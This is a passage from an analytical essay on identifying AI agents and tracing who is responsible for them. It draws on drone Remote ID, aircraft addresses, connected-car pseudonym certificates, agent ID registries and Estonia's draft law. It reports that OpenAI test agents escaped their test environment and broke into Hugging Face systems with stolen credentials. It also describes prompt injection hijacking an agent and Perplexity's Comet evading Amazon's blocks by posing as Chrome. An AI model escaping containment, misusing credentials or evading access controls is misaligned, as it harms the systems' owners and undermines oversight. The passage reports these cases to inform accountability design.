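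Tyler Brennan, who runs the drone-racing shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the court refused. It reasoned that people generally fly drones where others can see them, so they can't reasonably expect the location of the drone and its controls to stay private during a flight. Because Brennan had challenged the whole rule rather than a particular use of it, the court left room for a later case, for instance if the government stored the broadcasts and assembled long histories from them. American courts are now hearing the same dispute about plate readers.

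Many of the roughly 53,000 comments on the FAA's proposal objected to publishing the control station's position, and some operators feared that angry or dishonest strangers would use it to find them. Even before Remote ID existed, people had confronted drone pilots they could see. In 2014, a woman attacked a teenager who was flying a drone over a Connecticut beach. Remote ID also lets strangers find operators who are out of sight. The FAA kept the position in the message because police need to reach an operator while a dangerous flight is still under way.

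A session ID hides the operator's name from a stranger, but the broadcast still reveals the operator's location, and the operator may be alone with expensive equipment.

The risk is greatest in war. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had its own broadcast system, DroneID, before the American rule. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023), Schiller and colleagues decoded its messages and found them unencrypted, so anyone with the right radio could read the pilot's position. Soldiers in Ukraine were flying DJI drones, and an enemy who read their positions could direct artillery at them.

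Remote ID has also had practical difficulties. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement for six months because add-on modules were hard to find. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it, and that the FAA had no timetable for completing the tool that would let them look up registrations. So for a while, a police officer might not have known how to get an operator's name, even though a member of the public could find the operator's position with a phone.

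The rule does not require a digital signature either, so a cheap radio transmitter can broadcast correctly formatted messages for a drone that doesn't exist, or copy the serial number of a real one. An officer who goes to the claimed position and finds nobody can't tell from the message whether the operator has left or was never there.

### Aircraft with temporary addresses

Crewed aircraft were identified more openly than cars, because for decades both the mark and the American registry were public. Since January 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position about once a second, along with a 24-bit address that identifies the airframe. The broadcasts help controllers and other pilots avoid collisions. Hobbyists pick up the same signals with receivers that cost less than $100 and pool the results on public websites. Anyone could then look up the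 owner's name in the FAA's registry.

Jack Sweeney, a student in Florida, used such data to publish the movements of Elon Musk's jet. The FAA can remove an aircraft from the flight data it supplies to tracking websites, but it can't control the signals that volunteers receive themselves. It therefore also offers private owners a temporary address that doesn't appear under their name in the public registry. The FAA records which aircraft uses each temporary address, so controllers and investigators can still identify it.

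A temporary address gives an owner little protection. The owner can change it only every few weeks and use it only in US airspace. If a jet of the same model as Musk's leaves the airport where his is based and lands where he appears in public that afternoon, an observer can match the new address to his jet, because few other aircraft could have made that trip. The observer can then identify every later flight under that address. Sweeney did work out the temporary address that Musk's jet was using.

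Congress also moved towards a closed registry like the one for cars. A 2024 law lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses, and the FAA began taking requests in March 2025. By then others had copied the public records, so the change protects future owners better than existing ones.

### Cars that change their pseudonyms

Engineers working on connected cars tried to avoid the weaknesses of number plates. The cars would warn one another of danger by radio, broadcasting their position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. A receiving car has to verify that a warning comes from a genuine vehicle, but it doesn't have to identify whose vehicle it is. If each car signed its broadcasts with one permanent key, roadside receivers could track it more precisely than any plate reader.

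Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the leading American design, which carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. Each car receives many short-lived certificates, which are credentials that contain a public key and no name. Changing certificates makes it hard for listeners in two distant places to tell that they heard the same car. The system works as follows:

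1. **Enrolment.** A newly approved radio unit receives a long-lived enrolment certificate. It works like a passport that the car shows only to the credential system, never to other cars.
2. **Request.** The car sends a *registration authority* one starting key. This authority checks that the car is in good standing and turns the starting key into a large number of separate requests. It shuffles them with requests from other cars before passing them on.
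3. **Signing.** A different organisation, the *pseudonym authority*, signs a certificate for each request. It encrypts each one so that only the car can open it, and returns it through the registration authority.
4. **Rotation.** The car holds at least 20 certificates for each week. It signs its messages with one of them and switches to another after, say, five minutes.

The starting key saves the car from creating and uploading thousands of keys. The method, called *butterfly keys*, relies on a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can multiply a public value *G* by a secret number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards to the number. Suppose the car's secret is 7, though real secrets have up to 78 digits. The car sends 7*G* to the registration authority, which adds 5*G* and passes on 12*G*. The pseudonym authority adds 11*G*, puts 23*G* in the certificate as the public key, and sends the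 11 to the car in the encrypted reply. The car can already calculate the 5, so it adds 7, 5 and 11 to get its new secret key. Nobody else knows the 7, and the registration authority can't recognise 23*G* later because it never received the 11.

No single organisation can track a car with what it knows.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car asked for certificates | What the finished certificates contain |
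| Pseudonym authority | What each certificate contains | Which car received it |
| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the codes used to revoke a car | The other half |
| Location proxy | The network address a car connects from | The encrypted requests it passes on |

Insiders would have to collude across at least two parts of the system to learn anything useful for tracking. The design therefore requires separate organisations to run those parts, and its protection against insiders depends on how well the organisations are kept separate.

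Giving each car 20 certificates a week is a compromise. In an earlier trial, each certificate was valid for a single five-minute period, so a car needed 105,120 a year. The average American commutes for less than an hour a day, so more than 95 per cent of them would have gone unused. A set of 20 a week requires only 1,040 a year. But because all 20 are valid at the same time, someone who breaks into one car's radio can pose as 20 cars, enough to simulate a traffic jam. Security engineers call this a *Sybil attack*, and the reseller with four hundred shopping baskets is attempting the same thing. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes one pseudonym per message as ideal for privacy, but that would make the attack even worse unless something else limited how many a car could use at once.

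Revoking a car is difficult because it may hold three years of certificates, or 3,120 at 20 a week. Listing them all would make the revocation list enormous, and would also let anyone with old recordings connect the car's past journeys. Brecht and colleagues solve both problems with *linkage values*:

1. When the system prepares a car's certificates, each of the two linkage authorities picks a secret seed for the car. Every week it runs the seed through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate forwards and infeasible to reverse.
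2. Each certificate carries a code that combines values derived from both authorities' seeds for that week. To an outsider, the codes look unrelated.
3. If a car sends false warnings, other cars report the certificates it used to a *misbehaviour authority*, which decides whether to revoke it.
4. The pseudonym authority traces a reported certificate to the original request. The registration authority traces the request to the car's enrolment certificate, and blocks that car from getting more.
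5. The linkage authorities release the car's two seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them.
6. Every other car can now calculate the codes for this week and all later ones, and ignore messages that carry them. Nobody can calculate the codes for earlier weeks.

Publishing two numbers cancels up to 3,120 certificates, and no step requires the driver's name. Number plates don't allow this, because acting against a plate means finding the keeper or the car.

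In 2016, according to *The Key to Intelligent Transportation*, some standards bodies preferred the simpler approach of revoking only a car's long-term credential and letting its pseudonym certificates run out. That is reasonable if the car has a week's supply, but a car with three years' supply could go on sending false warnings until the last certificate expired.

The full system remains largely a design. It would have issued about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles under a rule that the US government proposed in January 2017 and withdrew in 2023. Pilot projects tested the cryptography, but nobody has shown that the organisations would stay separate over decades, or that the misbehaviour authority would judge reports fairly at that scale. A roadside camera could still read the car's plate, and Brecht and colleagues aimed only to keep the radio from making tracking any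 easier.

### Where agents differ from cars

A car can be in only one place at a time, so if cameras read the same plate in Leeds and then in London twenty minutes later, one of the plates is false. This test fails for agents, because Ruth may legitimately have fifty copies of hers comparing prices at fifty theatres. Brecht and colleagues also assume that each car keeps its keys in secure hardware, but software can copy an agent's key as easily as it can copy the agent. A limit for agents therefore has to apply to all copies together. Rate-limited anonymous credentials can do this, because two copies that draw on the same allowance use it up twice as fast.

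Vehicle registries also depend on cars lasting for years, whereas an agent may start, make one search and finish within a second. If a billion people each had agents that started a hundred helpers a day, a registry that numbered every helper would issue over 36 trillion numbers a year, about 120 times the yearly number of certificates in the system for connected cars. An agent registry modelled on number plates would make more sense if it registered something that lasts, such as a provider or a principal's account. The registered party could then give each helper a credential that expires within minutes, much as a connected car uses its enrolment certificate to get weekly pseudonyms.

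Short lives make revocation easier in one way. The connected-car design needs revocation lists because cars go for long periods without a connection and must store certificates in advance. Brecht and colleagues note that the lists would be unnecessary if vehicles could fetch certificates often enough for the system to refuse misbehaving ones. Agents can do this because they are nearly always online. Agents could not rely on revocation lists anyway, because the lists could fill up too quickly. A car with little memory needs to store only the 10,000 most important entries, or one for every 30,000 vehicles at full scale, whereas a reseller could create 10,000 misbehaving agents in an afternoon.

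Borders also matter more for agents than for cars. When a British driver takes a car to France, French police recognise the plate and licence under an international convention, and they can stop the car if something looks wrong. An agent can run in Ohio for a principal in Seoul while telephoning a restaurant in Lyon, without passing any border check. Aviation offers a better precedent. An international agency gives each country its own block of aircraft addresses, so a receiver anywhere can tell which registry to consult. An agent's credential could identify its issuer in the same way, although the restaurant would still have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar issuer.

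The rules on number plates work because an officer can stop a car that has none, compare its chassis number with its papers, and have it towed. The most important difference with agents is that a law requiring every agent to carry a mark would give nobody the same power over an unmarked one. Enforcement would have to work through things the agent needs, such as an account with its provider, a payment card, or the theatre's willingness to sell it a ticket.

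Despite these differences, an AI agent's identifiers can be divided as a car's are. Ruth's agent can show everyone that it is an AI, give each business a different pseudonym, and reveal her name only to someone with a reason to see it. The history of plate readers suggests that the pseudonym should also change before it accumulates a history, and that the law should limit what businesses record and share, as well as who may look up a name. The example of parking companies shows that the number of lookups needs a limit too, because a theatre that could pay a few pence to identify the person behind every abandoned basket would soon do so automatically.

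Remote ID shows why the public part of the mark needs to be chosen carefully. The FAA had a reason to require drones to broadcast the operator's position, because a drone can fall on somebody and the police may have only minutes to act. A restaurant booking involves no such emergency. If the restaurant only needs to match Ruth with her booking when she arrives, she could show a booking code at the door instead of giving her full name, and a stranger who overheard the call would learn nothing about who was coming.

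## How is a responsible person found after an agent does harm?

Suppose the owner of a rival restaurant tells an agent to book all twenty tables for Saturday at the restaurant where Ruth eats. The agent fills in the online booking form under twenty invented names. Nobody turns up, and the restaurant loses 1,500 euros. Whether the manager can find out who did it depends on what the agent showed when it booked.

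### Twenty empty tables

If the agent only labelled itself, each booking carries a line such as "made by an AI agent". That line doesn't identify anyone, because millions of agents could truthfully use the same label. The police might trace the network address behind the bookings, but they could do that without the label.

If the provider signed the agent's requests, the restaurant's server can identify the provider within seconds and without anyone's permission. The provider can then find the account behind the bookings, as long as it kept logs that connect requests to accounts. It can suspend the account itself, but it will usually want a court order or a police request before it gives a customer's name to a stranger. That can take months, and the name may be useless if the rival signed up with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card.

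A registered pseudonym leads to a registry that checked the rival's identity in advance. The lookup takes moments, so nearly all the delay comes from getting permission. The booking system could also have prevented the harm by detecting the same pseudonym on twenty bookings and cancelling them on Friday.

With a fully anonymous credential, nobody can name the rival, even if a court orders the issuer and the restaurant to pool their records. At most, the issuer could list every customer who held a credential that day.

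| What the agent showed | Whom it leads to | Who makes the link | Speed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI" label | Nobody | Nobody | Never | No authority would help |
| Provider's signature | The provider | The restaurant | Seconds | None |
| Provider's signature, with the provider's logs | The account holder | The provider | Weeks or months | Usually a court order or police request |
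| Registered pseudonym | The principal | The registry | Moments, once it has permission | Whatever the registry's rules demand |
| Anonymous credential | Nobody | Nobody | Never | A court order would produce no name |

Even a perfect trace leads to the principal, who may not be the culprit. If hidden text on a web page had hijacked Ruth's agent and made it book the tables, the records would lead to Ruth. An investigator would also need to know what had happened to that agent.

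### An identifier for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and the history of their exchange with the system. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. The provider's name doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the user account if both belong to the same user.

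The ID contains an identifier, a unique string that in the simplest version joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. Any other information the ID contains or links to is called an attribute. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system and its test results, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system deals with critical infrastructure.

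The links between instances matter when one agent starts others. In an example from the paper, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents with several providers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. After victims complain, the police obtain the providers' logs, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace network addresses instead, so in this case the IDs mainly save time. A user can also break a link by manually copying text from one session into a new one.

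An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption guards against the first attack and digital signatures against the second. Preventing the third requires a way to tie the ID to the agent's output. If that protection failed, the rival could book the tables under the ID of Ruth's agent, and Ruth would have to find the flaw in a system she knows nothing about. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

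Providers gain little by making their own customers traceable, so the pressure to adopt IDs would have to come from elsewhere. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Websites could allow fewer requests from agents without one. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, as a precedent. It became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. They recommended only limited experiments and wanted agents without IDs to keep their access to services.

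### A registry that holds the names

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a proposal in August that leads from an agent to a legally responsible person. It came out of a two-day workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies, regulators and industry. For Ruth, it would work like this:

1. **Registration.** Ruth's agent registers with a third-party registry, which records that she is its principal.
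2. **Pseudonyms.** The agent receives *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*. "Pairwise" means that the agent uses a different one with each business.
3. **Profile.** The registry also holds a profile of the agent. It lists the models the agent uses and the tests they have undergone, the provider, the principal, what the agent may do, and who gave it that authority. It can include other details, such as the agent's purpose.
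4. **Checks.** A business decides how much it needs to know. It can ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for particular items from the profile.
5. **Escrow.** A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data, including the link between the identifier and Ruth. It discloses what is needed only if the agent has caused harm and only after due process of law.

A restaurant might only confirm that an identifier exists before taking a booking. A bank that receives an order to move 50,000 euros could ask for proof of authority and the principal's name.

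Hadfield and colleagues say that companies could start without a new law or public body, because existing and proposed standards already cover much of what is needed. That is plausible for the identifiers and the profile, but the escrow is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as due process and whether a loss of 1,500 euros is enough to unmask a customer. Under the proposal, businesses could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". The pseudonym will protect Ruth very little if that means a form and a small fee, as when British parking companies look up a car's keeper, but few restaurants will bother if they need a court order.

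If businesses had to confirm every identifier with the registry, the registry would also learn which businesses Ruth's agent deals with. Signing the identifiers would avoid this, because businesses could check the registry's signature without contacting it.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tighter link between agent and person. It argues that possession of a secret key doesn't show that the right person is operating the agent or that the agent's program is unchanged. In the paper's prototype, the agent checks its owner's biometric data locally, and a blockchain records which user the agent belongs to. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the agent is running the registered program.

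This would expose a thief who replaced the program, but not the hidden text that hijacked Ruth's agent, because that text changes what the agent reads without changing the program. The blockchain record also lets anyone see which agents share an owner, though it conceals the owner's name.

### Anonymity that three bodies can lift together

A registry of pseudonyms links each pseudonym to a person in a table, and anyone who steals the table can unmask everybody. *Group signatures*, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, make such a table unnecessary. Any member of a group can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with one public key for the whole group. Only an *opening authority* with a special secret key can tell which member signed.

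In a common design, each signature contains the signer's encrypted identity and a zero-knowledge proof that this identity belongs to a registered member whose secret the signer knows. Without the proof, the rival could encrypt Ruth's identity or a meaningless string.

The encryption can use the same one-way arithmetic as the certificates for connected cars, with a public value *G*. Suppose the opening authority's secret is 7, it has published 7*G*, and the value *N* stands for the rival in the list of members.

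1. **Signing.** The rival's agent picks a random number, 3. It puts two values into the signature: 3*G*, and *N* + 21*G*, which is *N* plus three times the published key.
2. **Opening.** The authority multiplies 3*G* by its secret and gets 21*G*.
3. **Naming.** It subtracts 21*G* from the second value, which leaves *N*, and looks up *N* in the list.

The restaurant can't do the second step because it doesn't know the 7. The agent picks a new random number for every signature, so the restaurant also can't tell whether two signatures came from the same member. To count bookings per customer, it would need an extra tag that is fixed for each member at each site.

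An official who held the 7 could unmask anyone in secret. To prevent this, three bodies, such as a court, the registry and a data protection authority, can share the power. Each picks its own number, say 2, 1 and 4, and publishes that multiple of *G*. The three published values add up to 7*G*, which becomes the public key, although nobody ever knew the 7. To open the rival's signature, each body multiplies 3*G* by its own number. The results, 6*G*, 3*G* and 12*G*, add up to 21*G*, which no two bodies can compute without the third.

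If three bodies must each use their own number to open a signature, one bribed employee or one break-in is no longer enough to open it. Each body can also insist on seeing the court order and keep its own count of signatures opened. But any of the three can block a justified request, or make every signature permanently unreadable by losing its number. Designers can instead require any two of the three, which is more reliable but makes collusion easier.

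Splitting the key gives little protection if one government can give orders to all three bodies, so at least one of them should be outside its authority. A future government that obtained all three numbers could also open every old signature that businesses had stored. To reduce this risk, the bodies could choose new numbers each year and destroy the old ones once the time for bringing claims has passed. They would also need to limit how many signatures they open.

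### Estonia's code for agents

Estonia has come closest to an official registry. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, said the country could become the first to create official digital identities for AI agents. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, Michal wanted it to be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. An agent's authority would also be limited, for example to viewing data or spending up to a fixed sum. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* noted that the announcement gave no start date or enforcement plan and didn't specify which agents it would cover.

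Estonians already have digital identities and can authorise others to act for them, and a proposed plan would extend that system to AI agents. In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) called the plan much more modest than some headlines, which suggested that Estonia was about to give agents legal rights. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* described each agent's proposed code as a tracking number that would also log what the agent may do.

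By October, Estonia had narrowed its plan for registering AI agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government originally wanted to let people and companies register several agents each. Under the draft, only individuals can register initially, with one agent each. A shared register would link an agent's code to the person, so that the authorities could check whom the agent is acting for.

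Government bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft law on AI agents, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The State Chancellery approved it by the deadline, but no ministry did. Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need strong authentication and a signing method as secure as an Estonian ID card.

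The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. There is no sign that parliament had passed it by early December.

Ansper's objection is the most serious one for tracing harm. If an agent can state a code without proving that the code is its own, the rival can type Ruth's code into the booking form, and anyone who looks it up in the register will find the wrong person. A single code per person also raises a privacy concern, because businesses could link Ruth's bookings if they could see it.

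Other governments are considering making a company the responsible party. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a type of company that people would own and agents would run, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. CPO Magazine notes that Argentina's draft would not require a separate ID for each agent. The restaurant could sue the company, but the rival could avoid paying damages by using an agent company with no money. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might shift liability onto agents in this way.

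*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) offers a partial answer by proposing three levels of registration for agents. The lowest assigns a unique identifier. The middle one adds legal protections, including limited liability, as a reward for registering. The highest requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. Courts could remove the limit on liability in cases of abuse. With a bond, the restaurant could recover its 1,500 euros even if the rival had no money, whereas the other designs would give it only a name.

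### Twelve days to name OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Its logs contained more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which helped the company reconstruct the attack but not identify whose agents had carried it out.

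OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosed attack, unaware of its own role. Over the following weekend, OpenAI staff found signs that agents had escaped their test environment and began cancelling the login credentials involved. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some as well. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised from this reply that its own agents were the attacker.

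OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, twelve days after the attack began. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, dates the intrusion to 11 July, which makes the delay about ten days. OpenAI also said that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that it would notify their owners, who likewise depended on OpenAI to tell them.

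Hadfield and colleagues cite the breach as a reason for agent IDs. They note that investigators did "eventually" trace the agents to OpenAI but might not next time. However, a registry would probably not have helped here. OpenAI did not intend these agents to reach the internet, so it would have had no reason to register them for dealings with outsiders. The agents also used stolen credentials, which would have pointed to the credentials' owners. And Hugging Face could not have kept them out by requiring an ID for ordinary visits, because they did not enter that way.

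If OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to all outgoing traffic, Hugging Face might have found it in the logs and named OpenAI when the two companies spoke on 16 July. This would have worked only if the agents couldn't remove or bypass the identifier, and they had already escaped one set of restrictions. Instance IDs would more reliably have helped OpenAI's own staff work out which test runs were involved, once they started looking.

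The investigation succeeded because the operator examined its own records and then admitted what it had found. A criminal gang would have done neither.

### Registries as targets

A registry can do harm even when it names the right person. It would record which people use agents and, depending on the design, where those agents go. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal these records and that overreaching governments could force a provider to reveal its users. Businesses could also use the IDs of long-running agents like cookies, to learn what each agent's user likes. They might then rank users and unfairly refuse some.

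The danger grows if registration also requires a safety check. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, what it knows and what its user has asked it to do. An issuer that wanted to certify Ruth's agent as safe might demand to see all three, including her medical questions, her travel plans and her messages to friends. In a country without independent courts, the government could read this material, find everyone whose agent had looked up a banned newspaper, and cancel their registrations. If people needed agents for banking and work by then, the government could punish them severely in this way without a criminal trial.

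Collecting less information would protect against such a government better than splitting the opening keys, because the government could control every body that holds a key. The law could require detailed IDs only from agents that act for companies and public authorities, as it requires safety inspections of airlines and restaurant kitchens. A personal agent would need only a link to its user, which a court could open after a crime. The rival could avoid the detailed ID by booking the tables with a personal agent, but the court could still find the rival through that link.

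Copying makes it harder to decide what a registry should list. Ruth's agent may split into fifty copies to compare ticket prices, and one of them may go wrong. If all fifty share an identifier, a theatre that blocks it also blocks the other forty-nine. But if each copy has its own, an abusive user can replace a blocked copy with a new one. Chan and colleagues would give each copy a separate ID with a link to its ancestor, so that a theatre could choose how many copies to block. Hadfield and colleagues likewise want records of an agent's ancestry that work whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

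Splitting matters less for finding a person, because all fifty copies lead to Ruth. Merging is a bigger problem. If her agent combines with a neighbour's to negotiate a group discount and the merged agent defrauds the theatre, the records will list two principals, and possibly neither of them caused the fraud.

### Refusing agents without an ID

The most obvious objection is that people who plan to do harm won't register. They can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider can attach an ID, or pay a student 50 euros to register for them. Hadfield and colleagues add that an AI with no human principal could run itself on poorly monitored computers. A registry that contained only honest users would still have all the privacy risks, but it would mainly identify people whose agents had made mistakes.

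Supporters reply that relying parties can refuse unregistered agents where the stakes are high. In the scam example, Chan and colleagues suggest that the phone company could demand an ID before it connects an agent to the network. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for an ID and further information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. The scammer could still run an agent privately, but it couldn't do much damage without a phone line or a bank account. People who run their own agents honestly would need an easy way to get an ID. For this, Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing the certificates websites need for HTTPS.

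This reply is convincing only for acts that also require people to identify themselves. An unregistered agent that a bank turns away could pretend to be a human customer, but the bank would then ask for a passport. An agent that the restaurant's website turns away can fill in the form again as an ordinary visitor, because the restaurant doesn't check anyone's identity. To refuse unregistered agents, the restaurant would have to ask every diner for identification.

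A cheaper option for the restaurant is to charge a deposit. At 20 euros per table, it would have cost the rival 400 euros, and a card payment would have left a record that the police could trace to a bank.

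## Does being marked expose agents and their users to hostility, exclusion or attack?

Ruth's agent has a reason to identify itself if businesses turn away agents without an ID, but a reason not to if they treat identified agents worse. A receptionist may be less helpful to an AI caller, and a website may refuse to serve it. People may vandalise a machine in the street if they recognise it as an AI agent. A dishonest site may show misleading pages to visitors it knows are software. A mark doesn't cause these harms if others would have recognised the agent without it. The harms matter more when they affect Ruth or a bystander than when they affect only software.

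### Worse treatment

The largest recorded penalty for disclosure comes from telephone sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent, to slightly below the inexperienced workers' level. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

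The company bore the loss in that experiment, and some customers may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but the EU now requires disclosure at the start.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine. The calls offered them work, which may explain why fewer of them lost interest. Adding interjections and filler words made drivers 5.6 per cent more likely to respond and lengthened conversations by about a quarter, and these features still helped with disclosure. The deliberately robotic voice that Schneier and Raghavan proposed might therefore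 reduce responses further, though this experiment did not test one.

A customer could react to how a bot talks as well as to its label. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the two effects in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played with a person and others with a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the other half the opposite.

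The bots were better than people at sustaining cooperation, but only when they passed as human. Disclosing that they were bots cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage. People also cooperated less with human partners whom the researchers had described as bots, so the label itself reduced cooperation. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made almost no difference.

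The closest parallel to an agent that bargains for Ruth is a game played entirely by humans. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled "Human".

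Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others read that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing that a person would bear the loss therefore did little, if anything, to make players more generous. The gap also did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the gap to smaller payoffs within agreements, rather than to exclusion from them. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering about 2.4 points to the one labelled AI and about 3.3 to the other. Players labelled AI offered about 2.6 and 3.2. The AI-labelled players still joined 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for the others. A regulator who checked only whether businesses accept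 agents would miss the worse terms.

Being labelled an AI doesn't always bring a penalty. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of three people and one bot, which the screen described as either a human or an AI. Each player could contribute up to 100 tokens to a shared fund. The label made no detectable difference to contributions, and a further test indicated that any effect was smaller than five tokens. However, players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed and had no obvious way to punish or exploit it.

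Talking with an AI can also make people less likely to cheat it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people often cheated an AI that began by cooperating. After a single exchange of messages, they could sustain cooperation, and those who could communicate cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. Sustaining cooperation also required the agent's behaviour to match its words.

These findings suggest that Ruth has little to fear when her agent books a table at a restaurant with fixed prices. An agent haggling over a used car is in a weaker position, because the dealer can see that it is an agent and adjust the offer.

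In the experiments, people recognize agents by a label, so the results can't show what happens when people discover that an unlabelled agent is an agent. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on a related situation, in which people use AI in their work. Others trusted these users less after learning about it, and trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves. If the same is true of agents, going unlabelled helps only those that are rarely discovered.

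The penalty for disclosure will become harder to measure in real sales. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents, both AI systems identified themselves in the greeting, consistent with Californian and EU law. The trial had no undisclosed group for comparison, so it could not isolate the penalty.

### Exclusion

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that Amazon recognised without a mark. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page, while the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined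 to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

Amazon could recognise Comet anyway. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November.

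In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court called the assistant a tool, not a person. It concluded that the user was accessing the site, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

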